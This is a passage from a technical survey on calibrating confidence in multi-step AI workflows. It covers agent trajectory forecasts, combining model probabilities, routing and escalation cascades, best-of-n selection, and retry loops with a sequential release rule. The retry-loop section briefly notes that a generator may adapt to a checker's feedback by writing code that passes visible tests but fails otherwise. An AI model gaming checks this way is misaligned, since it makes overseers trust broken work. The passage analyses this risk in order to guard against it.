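The correlation between errors was distinguishable from zero only in the mathematics chains in a shared context, and only just. For these chains, the product of stated confidences averaged 0.840, while the product of the actual accuracies at the four positions was 0.372, so the model's overconfidence raised the estimate by 0.468. Ignoring the dependence between errors lowered it by 0.048, because 42.0% of the chains were right, compared with the 37.2% expected if errors were independent.

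Positive dependence makes the product too low, so it can't explain a product that is far too high. In that case, the first thing to check is the calibration of the individual steps. The fitted formula in the table supports this because it removed most of the error without accounting for dependence. It is a logistic regression on five summaries of the step confidences, such as their mean and minimum.

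Errors have little chance to spread between unrelated questions, so Lin and colleagues also used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which each action changes what the agent can do next. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs of up to 50 steps across 134 games. A planning program with access to the solution marked each step correct if it did not lengthen the remaining route to the goal. The researchers compared repeated runs of the same game so that differences in difficulty between games could not produce the correlation.

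By step 20, the chance of a run without a wrong step was 0.622, while the product of the success rates was 0.490. By step 50, the figures were 0.274 and 0.139, so the product was about half the true probability because the steps were dependent.

The measured correlation depended heavily on the definition of a correct step. For Qwen it was 0.035 under the lenient definition just given, 0.178 if a step only had to be an action the game allowed, and 0.395 if it had to bring the goal closer. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations under the same three definitions were 0.021, 0.267 and 0.265, and the 0.021 could be due to chance. A single correlation for "the agent's steps" therefore means little unless the definition of a correct step is also given.

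In this game, runs with even one wrong step usually failed. The first wrong step came about a third of the way through Qwen's flawed runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's, and both models' average confidence in that step was above 0.84. In roughly 60% of the flawed runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake. Yet only 10% of Qwen's flawed runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent recovering.

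Some methods try to model the dependence between steps instead of ignoring it. In *UProp*, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) divide the uncertainty at each step into the step's own uncertainty and uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions. They estimate the inherited part by sampling alternative decisions along the way. Their score was better than earlier ones at ranking right results above wrong ones, by 2.3 to 11 percentage points on a scale where chance is 50%. But the score isn't a probability, so a program would still need labelled runs to convert it into a probability of success.

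### Checking a forecast during the run

An agent can avoid multiplying probabilities by forecasting the outcome of the whole run directly. Lin and colleagues asked for such a forecast at every step, paired each one with the run's outcome, and computed the ECE over all the pairs, which they call trajectory-checkpoint ECE.

A pooled error can hide errors in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-32B had up to six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. Its pooled error was 0.125, but its average forecast was too low early in the run and much too high later. The last column gives the gap after an isotonic correction fitted to all the forecasts together.

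| Step | Runs that reached it | Average forecast | Share that succeeded | Gap in percentage points | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −16.6 | −7.2 |
| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +16.3 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +27.8 | +26.3 |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +28.3 | +31.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +32.0 | +41.4 |

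Most runs ended after three steps, and 77% of those succeeded. Most of the runs that continued were going badly, but the forecasts did not fall enough to reflect this. The correction lowered the pooled error to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at steps 4 to 6 about as large as before. Few runs lasted that long, so they had little effect on the pooled error, but a program that monitors an agent needs reliable forecasts for those runs in particular.

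The more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 71.7% of the same questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for Qwen, but it was overconfident at every step and had a pooled error of 0.248. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were too low by 0.117 over the first ten steps and too high by 0.420 over the last ten. Its confidence in single steps was too low throughout, so correcting that confidence would not have corrected the forecasts, or vice versa.

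Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a simple formula that used only the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld the formula was better on every measure. Its Brier score was 0.168 on Qwen's runs, compared with 0.300 for the model's own forecasts. Llama's forecasts were worse than useless for ranking, since a moment in a successful run received a higher forecast than one in a failed run only 29% of the time. After isotonic correction, their pooled calibration error was below 0.001, but only because the correction had turned them into a nearly constant forecast. On HotpotQA, where runs were short, the step number had much less advantage. Whether an agent's own forecast adds anything to the step count therefore has to be measured for each task. (Other researchers have trained separate confidence scores on whole runs, which these tests did not include.)

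### Averaging opinions about the same fact

A program may have several probabilities for the same fact, for example if the shop asks two models whether a message is a refund request. If both give 0.8, their average is also 0.8, although two separate judgements ought to be stronger evidence than one.

Suppose half of all messages ask for a refund. Each model gives 0.8 to 80% of the refund requests and 20% of the other messages, and 0.2 to the rest, so each is calibrated. If the models' mistakes are independent within each kind of message, both give 0.8 to 64% of the requests and 4% of the others. Of every 68 such messages, 64 ask for a refund, which is 94%. In terms of odds, the rule is

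combined odds = odds from model 1 × odds from model 2 / odds of the base rate.

The combined odds here are 4 × 4 / 1 = 16, or a probability of 0.94. If only 20% of messages asked for a refund, two calibrated scores of 0.8 would be stronger evidence, because each would be further above the base rate. The combined odds would then be 64, or a probability of 0.98.

The average is too close to 0.5 when both models give low probabilities or both give high ones. When both give 0.2, for example, only 6% of the messages ask for a refund. The average is accurate when the models disagree: it is 0.5, and half of the messages ask for a refund.

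In 2010 the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that a weighted average of individually calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated unless the forecasts always agree. The result holds for any positive weights that sum to one, and the forecasts need not be independent.

A short argument shows why for two forecasts, p₁ and p₂, with equal weights. Let m be their average and Y the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Because p₁ is calibrated, the average of Y × p₁ over all cases equals the average of p₁², and the same holds for p₂. The average of Y × m is therefore the average of (p₁² + p₂²)/2. If m were calibrated, this would have to equal the average of m². But

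(p₁² + p₂²)/2 − m² = ((p₁ − p₂)/2)²,

which is positive whenever the forecasts differ. The positive difference also means that outcomes vary more strongly than the average forecast does, so high averages tend to be too low and low averages too high.

Averaging can still improve on the individual models. In the example, each model alone has a Brier score of 0.160, the average 0.131, and the odds formula 0.118. The theorem also applies only when the individual forecasts are calibrated. If the models are overconfident, averaging pulls their probabilities towards the middle, which can improve calibration. This fits the good results Ovadia and colleagues got by averaging models on shifted data.

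Multiplying odds has the opposite weakness, giving an overconfident probability if the models share mistakes. If both models give 0.8 but the second only copies the first, the combined probability should be 0.8, but the formula gives 0.94. If the second copies the first half the time and judges independently otherwise, the correct figure is 0.86. Shared mistakes are likely in practice. Lin and colleagues warn that agents with the same underlying model, context or earlier messages can fail together, so a shared error looks like a confident consensus.

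With labelled cases, the shop doesn't have to guess how far the models' mistakes overlap. It can extend Platt scaling to two inputs:

new log-odds = a + b₁ × log-odds from model 1 + b₂ × log-odds from model 2.

For two calibrated models with independent mistakes, b₁ and b₂ are both 1. If one model copies the other, b₁ and b₂ sum to 1. The fit therefore estimates how much the second model's judgement adds, and it can also correct the models' calibration.

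### Applying a written rule to several readings

Sometimes a written rule defines the final answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typed decision model trained for a single organisation, using the example of a public legal office that has to decide how urgent each court communication is. The office's rule assigns urgency level 2 to an appeal without an injunction or a sanction, at least level 3 if there is an injunction, and level 4 if there is a deadline in hours.

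A program that applies the rule to the most likely answer to each question discards the uncertainty in those answers. If three warning signs each have a probability of 0.3, the most likely answer to each is "no", and the program would treat the case as free of warnings. But if the signs are independent, the probability that at least one is present is about 0.66.

Antunes and colleagues instead apply the rule to every combination of answers. The model gives probabilities for the type of act, for an injunction and for a sanction, and the program reads the deadline from the record. For each combination, it multiplies the three probabilities, then adds the results for all combinations that the rule assigns to the same level:

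P(urgency = k) = sum of P(act) × P(injunction) × P(sanction) over the combinations that lead to level k.

The rule for combining the answers stays in readable code, and the final probability reflects the uncertainty in each answer. A model trained to output urgency directly could identify all the facts correctly and still combine them wrongly.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the facts are independent for the given communication. Suppose the act is certainly an appeal, there is no deadline in hours, and the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to an injunction and 0.2 to a sanction. The formula gives level 2 a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. But a court may impose a fine to enforce an injunction, so the two may not be independent. If sanctions came only with injunctions, the probability of level 2 would be 0.70, and if the two never occurred together, it would be 0.50. Antunes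 and colleagues note that each reading must be calibrated, but all three results are consistent with calibrated readings.

Only the dependence that remains after the model has read the text matters. Injunctions and sanctions may often appear together in the office's mail, but if a letter clearly states both, the model can give each a probability near 1 and the product will be nearly right. Errors come from unclear letters, because the same vague sentence can leave both facts in doubt.

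One remedy is to ask a single question whose options are the combinations of answers, such as "injunction only" and "both". Two yes-or-no facts need four options and three need eight, so this works only for short rules. Another remedy, which Antunes and colleagues suggest for decisions that depend on each other, is to write the first answer into the state before asking the second question. The second probability then serves as the conditional probability in the chain rule.

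They use a similar sequence of questions to route communications through an organisation chart, choosing a department first and then a unit within it. They list three ways to score a route. If the probabilities at three levels are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the product is 0.49, the geometric mean is 0.79 and the minimum is 0.6. The product is the probability that the whole route is right if each later probability is accurate given that the earlier choices were right. The other two scores don't estimate that probability, but they may be useful for ranking routes.

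### Do answers to related questions agree?

All these formulas assume that a model's probabilities for related questions are consistent with each other, which calibration doesn't require in each individual case. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim being supported and 0.6 to it not being supported. Someone who paid 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the claim is supported, and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it isn't, would spend 1.30 and get back exactly 1 either way. Probabilities that rule out such guaranteed losses are called coherent.

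Li and colleagues tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which was right. For each label, they asked the models separately whether it was right, whether it was *not* right, and whether one of the other two was right. They also asked the models to choose among all three. The test did not require knowing the correct answers, because the laws of probability determine how the responses should be related.

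The probabilities that a label was right and that it was not right should sum to one. Over 480 such pairs, they missed by this much on average:

| Model and probability | Average miss | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token | 0.293 | 41.7% |

The last column matters most for a program with a threshold of 0.5, because it counts the pairs in which the program would accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both. Using Qwen's token probabilities, the program would reject both in 196 of the 480 pairs. Jev was much more coherent, but its average miss was about five times what random variation between identical requests would cause. Its misses were largest where it was uncertain, which is also where answers are most likely to fall near a threshold.

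Incoherence can also prove miscalibration when the correct labels are unknown. Since exactly one of three labels applies to each item, calibrated probabilities must average one third across the labels. Jev's yes-or-no probabilities averaged 0.380, and the three for each item summed to 1.14 on average, so they were too high overall. This error can't appear in Jev's choice question, because its probabilities always sum to one. For the same label, the yes-or-no and choice probabilities differed by 0.09 on average, so a threshold set with one type of question may not suit the other.

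Coherent probabilities can still be uninformative or miscalibrated. A model that gave each label one third and its negation two thirds for every item would pass all of these tests without providing any information. Rescaling Jev's three probabilities to sum to one makes them coherent with each other, but checking whether the rescaled probabilities are calibrated requires labelled cases.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested whether probabilities from Jev and the English version of Laya obey the chain rule. Each of the 2,500 short texts, drawn from three datasets, had a specific label within a broad category. One dataset, CLINC150, has 150 kinds of request in ten domains. Joy asked each model to choose the domain, to choose directly among all 150 requests, and to choose among the requests within each domain, assuming that domain was correct. The probability of a domain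 times the probability of a request within it should equal that request's probability from the direct question.

Joy compared each model's broad-category probabilities with the sums of its direct probabilities for the labels in each category, and the two often disagreed. The distance between them, half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged between 0.219 and 0.349 for Jev, depending on the dataset, and between 0.424 and 0.689 for Laya. A distance of 0.25 means that a quarter of the probability would have to move between categories to make the two agree.

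On CLINC150, replacing the direct probabilities with the products lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points but raised Laya's by 21.3. Accuracy changed in the same directions on the other two datasets. Breaking a decision into smaller ones can therefore help one model and harm another.

The wording and the number of options changed along with the structure of the decision, so Joy's results can't show which of these caused the disagreement. Laya's built-in temperatures probably contributed, since they make its probabilities more extreme for long lists of options and less extreme for very short ones.

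How code combines the two stages matters even when the answers are coherent. In Joy's example, one category has a probability of 0.55 and its best label has 0.51 within it, while another category has 0.45 and its best label has 0.90. A program that commits to the more likely category picks a label with a total probability of 0.28. Multiplying the category and label probabilities in both categories before choosing gives the other label, at 0.405.

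Such a combination can improve accuracy while making calibration worse. On MASSIVE, the collection of voice-assistant requests that Brom also used, the products raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points but increased its ECE from 0.046 to 0.124. A team that switched to the two-stage version for its accuracy would have to recalibrate the combined probabilities before setting a threshold on them.

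## Branches, escalation and retries

A threshold in a workflow splits cases between branches. At the shop, messages that fail a gate go to a stronger model or an employee, so the stronger model rarely receives an easy message. Even if its probabilities are calibrated across all messages, they may be miscalibrated for the ones it receives.

### How routing changes the population

Suppose the stronger model answers 1,000 test messages and assigns a probability of 0.9 to each answer. It is right on 95% of the 800 easy messages and 70% of the 200 hard ones, or 760 + 140 = 900 in total, so it is calibrated on the test set. In the workflow, the first model handles the easy messages and escalates only the hard ones. The stronger model still assigns 0.9 to its answers, but it is right on only 70% of the messages it receives. Customers send the same mix of messages as before, so the covariate shift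 comes entirely from the workflow.

The size of the error depends on how strongly routing and correctness are related among cases with the same score. If the second model was calibrated before routing and gives an answer the probability q, then

P(right | q, escalated) = q + Cov(right, escalated | q) / P(escalated | q).

In the example, 14% of the messages at 0.9 are both escalated and right. If escalation and correctness were unrelated, the share would be 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. The covariance is the difference, −0.04. Dividing it by the 20% of messages that are escalated gives −0.20, the drop from 0.9 to 0.7.

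Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, use this identity to prove that a calibrated score stays calibrated on the selected cases if and only if the covariance is zero at every score. In other words, the second model must be calibrated given both its own score and the route taken:

P(right | q, route) = q.

A gate that uses only the model's own score always meets this condition, as explained in the section on thresholds. An exact model also meets it, unless the routing uses information the model doesn't have, such as the customer's order history.

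Somani and colleagues measured the effect on a large advertising platform. A model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search, and several filters then remove ads before an auction. Before filtering, the model's ECE was 1.56 percentage points in one region and 1.85 in another. Among the ads that survived the filters, the same model's ECE was 7.84 and 8.09 points. Nearly all of the increase arose within groups of ads with similar scores, because the filters kept ads that were less relevant than their scores implied. Recalibrating the model on all ads could not have removed that error. A correction fitted on the surviving ads lowered the ECE to 3.14 and 2.34 points.

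In simulations of selection on two public datasets, the average error stayed below one percentage point when the selection rule used the same information as the score. When the rule also used information hidden from the score, the error grew to about seven points on an advertising dataset but stayed below one point on a dataset of short videos. The error therefore has to be measured for each workflow.

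### Measured gaps after escalation

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of typed decision models, some of which can reason before they answer. Each model that can reason contains a gate and two branches. It first gives probabilities directly. If the highest is below 0.9, it writes out its reasoning and gives a second set of probabilities. The final answer is then a weighted average of the two sets, with 75% of the weight on the second.

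For 11 of the 12 models tested, answers that had gone through reasoning were less accurate than other answers with the same reported confidence. Cascades, in which one model passes its uncertain cases to a larger one, had the same problem. The table gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for the cases that took the second route. Ordinary calibration fits the correction to all cases, while route-aware calibration also uses the first model's confidence.

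| Workflow | Settings tested | Ordinary calibration | Route-aware calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning when uncertain | 9 models, 10% to 50% of cases routed | Up to +16 | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Cascade of two models | 7 pairs, 30% of cases escalated | +2.3 to +8.4 | −0.6 to +0.5 |
| Fast model with a separate reasoner | 21 settings, 30% of cases deferred | −10.7 to +18.1 | −7.4 to +4.4 |

The last row uses public records from Bailo's *System Switch* (2026), a system that passes a fast model's least confident decisions to a reasoning model. On average, the reasoner's accuracy on the deferred decisions differed by 8.3 points from its accuracy on all decisions, so testing it on all decisions would have given the wrong figure for the deferred ones. Route-aware calibration reduced the gap to 2.1 points.

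Some of the gaps are negative, so routing can also make a model underconfident. When the first model has low confidence, the case is usually hard for both models. But on tasks that require calculation, it may be a case that a model would get wrong with a quick answer and right with a few lines of working. Without labelled cases from the route itself, it is hard to predict whether routing will make a model overconfident or underconfident.

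To fit the route-aware correction, Zhuang and colleagues group the cases by the first confidence, then fit isotonic regression to the second confidence within each group. In the shop's example, this could separate the hard messages from the easy ones even though the stronger model gives both 0.9. However, the correction still left overconfidence of up to 6.1 points on datasets not used in the fitting.

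When a cascade has several gates in a row, each one changes which inputs reach the next. In *CalexNet*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2025) study image classifiers with extra exits after their early layers. An image leaves at the first exit where the confidence is high enough, so the later layers don't have to run. Developers usually set every exit's threshold on the full validation set. But a later exit receives only the images that no earlier exit accepted, so its accuracy on the full set overstates its accuracy on the images it receives.

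Suppose the second exit's confidence exceeds its threshold on 1,000 validation images, but 900 of them would have left at the first exit in use. The second exit is right on 98% of those 900 and on 70% of the other 100. Its accuracy is 95.2% on all 1,000 images but would be only 70% in use. Aperstein and Apartsin therefore run the validation images through the cascade and set each exit's threshold using only the images that reach it. They also give such images more weight when training the exit. Combined with a change to the training target, these methods matched or exceeded the accuracy of three earlier methods for a given saving in computation.

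### Separate thresholds for each route

An error target for the whole workflow doesn't protect each route. If 90% of accepted answers come directly from the first model and 3% of those are wrong, the overall error rate can meet a 5% target even if 23% of the remaining answers are wrong:

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%.

This may be acceptable if all errors are equally serious, but not if errors on the escalated cases are more serious than others, or if one group of customers sends most of those cases.

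Zhuang and colleagues found such differences in practice. They chose thresholds with a fixed-order test similar to Learn then Test and checked them on 20 random splits of the data. On a set of difficult decisions in Chinese, their 4-billion-parameter model had an error rate of about 28% among accepted answers from the reasoning route, exceeding the 5% target in all 20 splits. When they tested each route separately, no threshold for the reasoning route met the target, so the workflow accepted none of its answers. The error rate for the whole workflow was then 4.6%.

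The direct route can also be the weaker one. On examples similar to the same model's training data, only 2% of its final answers could be accepted within a 5% error target, because some of its direct answers were confident and wrong. Accepting only answers that had gone through reasoning raised coverage to 23%, even though the direct answers were well calibrated and the reasoned ones were overconfident by 4 points.

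### When the second model makes the same mistakes

Escalation can save a lot of money. In one study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, Jev with a stronger judge as a fallback scored 92.5, while the stronger judge alone scored 93.1, and the combination incurred 57% of the stronger judge's fee. In another, text-labelling cascades matched a language model's results at 27% to 56% of its cost. But these savings don't mean a cascade is more accurate than its stronger model.

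Suppose the first model accepts 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 650 of them right, and the second model gets 240 of the 300 escalated cases right. The cascade then gets 890 right. If the second model would get only 610 of the accepted cases right, using it for every case would give 850 right answers, 40 fewer than the cascade. If it would get the same 650 right, the cascade saves money but is no more accurate. Any gain in accuracy comes from accepted cases that the first model gets right and the second would get wrong.

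Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found few such cases. They gave Jev and three inexpensive language models 5,003 judgements to make about essays, chatbot replies and other texts, using written criteria, and compared the results with human labels. From each of seven sets with graded criteria, they took Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers. The language models gave the same answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these cases, or 96.0%. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other cases with the same criterion and label.

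More expensive models from the same companies barely helped, repeating 94.8% of the errors, compared with an expected 52.0%. A gate does not escalate its most confident answers, so these errors would remain in any ordinary cascade. Raising the threshold enough to escalate them would have corrected few of them. The inexpensive judges also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, an open decision model built on Qwen3.8-27B.

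Some of these answers may not be mistakes. Among cases labelled by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed, and an answer that differs from the majority there may be defensible. But the language models also repeated errors on cases where the raters were unanimous, so disagreement among raters can't be the whole explanation.

Rao and Callison-Burch then used the recorded verdicts to calculate how cascades would have performed. With thresholds chosen on separate data, cascades that started with Jev and fell back on the inexpensive judges gained at most 1.5 percentage points over the best single judge, and they did worse on six of the nine sets. Cascades were much more useful for reducing costs, and on seven of the nine sets, one matched the best language model for less than half the price.

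Escalating more cases can lower accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a cascade of three models on detecting several types of false statement in generated text. For three types, accuracy was highest when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of the cases, and eventually fell as it passed on more. For another type, the cascade was less accurate than the strongest decision model alone at every escalation rate tested.

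The usual rule of escalating when the first model is unsure considers only half of the decision. If the first answer has a 55% chance of being right and the second model would be right on 50% of such cases, escalation lowers accuracy, however unsure the first model is. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) therefore proposes calibrating the expected benefit of replacing the first answer,

P(second model right) − P(first model right),

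which can be negative. Zhuang and colleagues' results illustrate both parts of it. On a set of 7,800 decisions that they designed to require computation, their largest model reasoned about 61% of the cases. Reasoning corrected 1,783 wrong answers and spoiled 94 right ones. On held-out examples similar to the training data, where the direct answers were already good, the same gate raised accuracy by only 2.5 points.

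The benefit of escalation also depends on how well a simpler fallback would do. *System Switch* found that deferring the fast model's least confident decisions to a reasoner worked better than deferring random ones, and that the advantage grew with the fast model's ability to detect its own failures. In real-time games, however, a fixed rule behind the same confidence gate made as much progress as the reasoner. The reasoner reduced deaths but did not get the player closer to the exit.

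A team can't use ordinary logs to learn the benefit of a step, because the logs record only what happened on the route the program took. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Skip*, prove this by describing two situations with identical logs. In one, skipping a checking step would never have mattered, and in the other it would have ruined some of the results. To distinguish them, the team has to run some cases both with and without the step. When Xu and colleagues did this for a workflow with two solvers, a checker and a summariser, the checker sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, skipping the checker when a trained rule predicted no harm raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.4% and used 25% fewer tokens. Agreement between the two solvers was not a safe enough reason to skip the checker, since both could choose the same wrong option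 or write the same bug.

### Which answers matter on each branch

When a program has branches, the accuracy of its individual answers can be a poor guide to the accuracy of its decisions. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests models on eight situations that change from second to second, such as a support call in which a customer pays by card. At each moment, the model answers six or seven questions. One selects the route (payment, service, hold or wrap-up). Whether the call recorder should run matters on every route, but what to do about a waiting customer matters only on the hold route.

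A decision counts as right only if the route and every answer used on it are right. If the model chooses "service" during a payment, the decision is wrong even if the model answered every payment question correctly. If the model correctly chooses "payment", a wrong answer about the waiting customer does not make the decision wrong, because the program never uses that answer.

Suppose a router chooses among three branches, each with one question of its own, and the program asks all three questions about every message. The router is right on 90% of messages. A branch's question is right 95% of the time on messages that belong on the branch, but only 40% of the time on others, where it may have no sensible answer. The average accuracy of the three questions is (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 3 = 58%, if each branch has a third of the messages. The program's decisions are right much more often:

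P(decision right) = P(route right) × P(branch answer right | route right) = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The branch's 95% leaves out the one message in ten that the router sends to the wrong place, so it is not the chance that the final decision is right. The second factor may also differ from the question's accuracy in a general test, because correctly routed messages are likely to be easier than average.

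Escalation also takes time, and a right answer can become wrong while the program waits for it. When response time was ignored, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort made the right decision for 99.9% of the states in Lin and Wang's test, compared with 62.4% for Jev. But the program keeps applying each decision until the next one arrives. Averaged over different speeds of change, it was applying a right decision 49.5% of the time with Astra and 58.5% with Jev, which responded in about a quarter of a second. Letting Perplexity's Decider answer first and Astra correct it later raised the figure to 69.5%, the best of any system in the test. A fallback's accuracy on stored cases is a poor guide to its accuracy in a live workflow if the facts can change before it answers.

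### Choosing the answer with the highest score

Instead of escalating a case, a program can generate several answers, have a checker score each one and keep the highest-scoring answer. This tends to improve the answer but makes its score too high, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

Suppose ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, and the checker's score for each is 0.70 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The scores are right on average, but the highest of the ten will typically be about 0.85. If the program selects the answer with the highest score, it gets the one with the largest positive error, and that answer's chance of being right is still 70%.

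Calibration removes this form of the curse. In this example, an answer scored 0.85 has a 70% chance of being correct, so a correction fitted on individual answers would change every score to 0.70. Choosing the answer with the highest calibrated score is then safe if the answers are unrelated, because the other scores contain no information about the chosen answer. But answers to the same question are related, since some questions are harder than others.

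Suppose half of all questions are easy. On easy questions, 80% of the answers receive the checker's high mark, and 90% of those are right. On hard questions, only 20% receive it, and 40% of those are right. Among all the answers with the high mark, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% are right, so the checker is calibrated if it assigns them a probability of 0.80. Now the program generates ten answers to each question and picks one with the high mark, if there is one. Nearly every easy question has such an answer, but so do 89% of the hard ones. The share from hard questions therefore rises from a fifth of the high-marked answers to almost half of the chosen answers, and only 66% of the chosen answers are right.

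Zhuang and colleagues observed the same thing with their 9-billion-parameter model as the checker. Of the individual answers it scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 92% were right. When they kept only the highest-scoring of 32 answers to each problem, 78% of the chosen answers in that range were right. They also tested 113 other combinations of generator and checker with 16 answers per problem, after calibrating the scores on individual answers. The scores of the chosen answers were overconfident in 111 of these combinations. The gap grew with the number of answers in every run.

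Thresholds fail for the same reason. In tests that selected the best of 16 answers, with a 5% target for wrong answers, thresholds chosen on individual answers missed the target for 44 of 67 combinations, while thresholds chosen on the selected answers never missed it.

Exact posterior probabilities avoid the curse. A posterior probability is the chance that an answer is right given the evidence, which here must cover everything the program uses to choose, including the other answers' scores. In the example, if eight of ten answers have the high mark, the question is almost certainly easy and the chosen answer has a 90% chance of being right. If only two have it, the question is almost certainly hard and the chance is 40%. Choosing the answer with the highest posterior probability then adds no information, so that probability remains correct.

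In Zhuang and colleagues' data, the other scores do help predict whether an answer is right. They divided the answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 into three groups by the average score of the competing answers. In the group with the lowest average, 75.6% were right, compared with 93.4% and 98.3% in the other two. Their correction therefore uses the average score and the number of answers as well as the chosen answer's own score. They tested it with five checkers on datasets not used for the fitting. Before correction, the chosen answers' scores were overconfident by 0.8 to 14.6 points, and the correction reduced this to at most 0.3 points.

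### Retrying until an answer passes

A retry loop generates answers until one passes a check. Suppose the checker passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, then out of every 100 answers, 45 right and 5 wrong answers pass on average, so 90% of accepted answers are right. If the generator is right only 5% of the time, 4.5 right and 9.5 wrong answers pass on average, so only 32% of accepted answers are right.

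This is the base-rate shift described earlier, with the generator's accuracy as the base rate. In both cases, passing the check multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9, but those odds start at 1 to 1 in the first case and 1 to 19 in the second.

The loop also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose a workflow receives 500 tasks on which the generator is right half the time and 500 on which it is right 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the last.

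| Attempt | Answers accepted, easier tasks | Answers accepted, harder tasks | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 70 | 77% |
| 2 | 125 | 60 | 71% |
| 3 | 63 | 52 | 64% |
| 5 | 16 | 38 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 18 | 34% |

Easier tasks leave the loop early, so an answer that passes on the tenth attempt almost certainly belongs to a harder task. A pass therefore justifies less confidence with each attempt. If the program retries until every task has an accepted answer, 61% of the answers are right, compared with 77% of those accepted on the first attempt. Without retries, it would have no accepted answer for 680 of the 1,000 tasks, so the team has to weigh coverage against accuracy.

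If the generator can never solve a task, retrying only raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer. Each wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% after ten attempts and approaches 100% as attempts continue. In many workflows, the generator also receives the checker's reason for rejecting its last answer. It may then adapt to satisfy the checker without solving the task, for instance by writing a program that passes the visible tests but fails on other inputs. The share of wrong answers that pass would then rise above 10% during the loop.

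### Releasing an answer only on accumulated evidence

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, propose a stopping rule that takes the repeated attempts into account. They compare an ordinary retry loop to a researcher who keeps testing until one result looks significant. Their rule is always valid, which means that its error guarantee holds no matter when the loop stops. It needs only the checker's scores and works as follows:

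1. Before deployment, collect wrong answers that received high scores from the checker. A stronger test, such as a larger set of software tests, identifies which answers are wrong.
2. When a new answer arrives, count how many of the n scores in this collection are at least as high as its own. Add one and divide by n + 1 to get a p-value. A small p-value means that even the most convincing failures rarely scored so high.
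3. Convert the p-value into a factor that is above 1 for small p-values and below 1 for large ones, and multiply it by the factors from all earlier attempts.
4. Release the current answer when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false release. If this doesn't happen within the permitted number of attempts, release nothing.

One suitable factor is 0.5/√p. With 99 failures in the collection, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which gives a factor of 5. The product has to reach 20 when α = 0.05, so a single answer is never enough. Two answers in a row at p = 0.01 would bring it to 25. If every answer had p = 0.04, each factor would be 2.5, and the program would release the fourth answer, when the product is 39. An unconvincing answer at p = 0.5 would make release harder by multiplying the product by 0.71.

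If the p-values are valid, each factor averages at most 1 on a task that the workflow can't solve, whatever happened on earlier attempts. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long they play. The same limit applies to the running product, which statisticians call an e-process, so the program has at most a 5% chance of releasing anything on such a task.

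This limits P(release | the workflow can't solve the task), not the share of released answers that are wrong. Suppose the workflow can solve half of its tasks and releases an answer for 60% of those. Then up to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.30) = 7.7% of its releases are for tasks it can't solve. If it can solve only a tenth of its tasks, this upper limit rises to 43%. Some of the answers it releases for solvable tasks will also be wrong.

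The p-values are valid only if, at every attempt, an unsolvable task is no more likely to produce a high score than a random draw from the collected failures. Cho and Sun collect high-scoring failures in particular to make this plausible. But the scores may drift during a long loop, as when the generator adapts to the checker. Let ε be a limit on how far the p-values' distribution moves from the assumed one at any attempt, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event. Let M be the largest possible factor. After T attempts, the limit on false releases is

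α(1 + Mε)^T.

With α = 0.05, M = 5 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 13% after 10 attempts and 87% after 30. A drift of two percentage points would be hard to detect in a test of single answers, yet it leaves almost no guarantee in a long loop. The actual risk may be much lower than this worst case, but the protection still requires a fixed maximum number of attempts. A team also has to rebuild the collection of failures whenever it changes the generator, the checker or the type of task.

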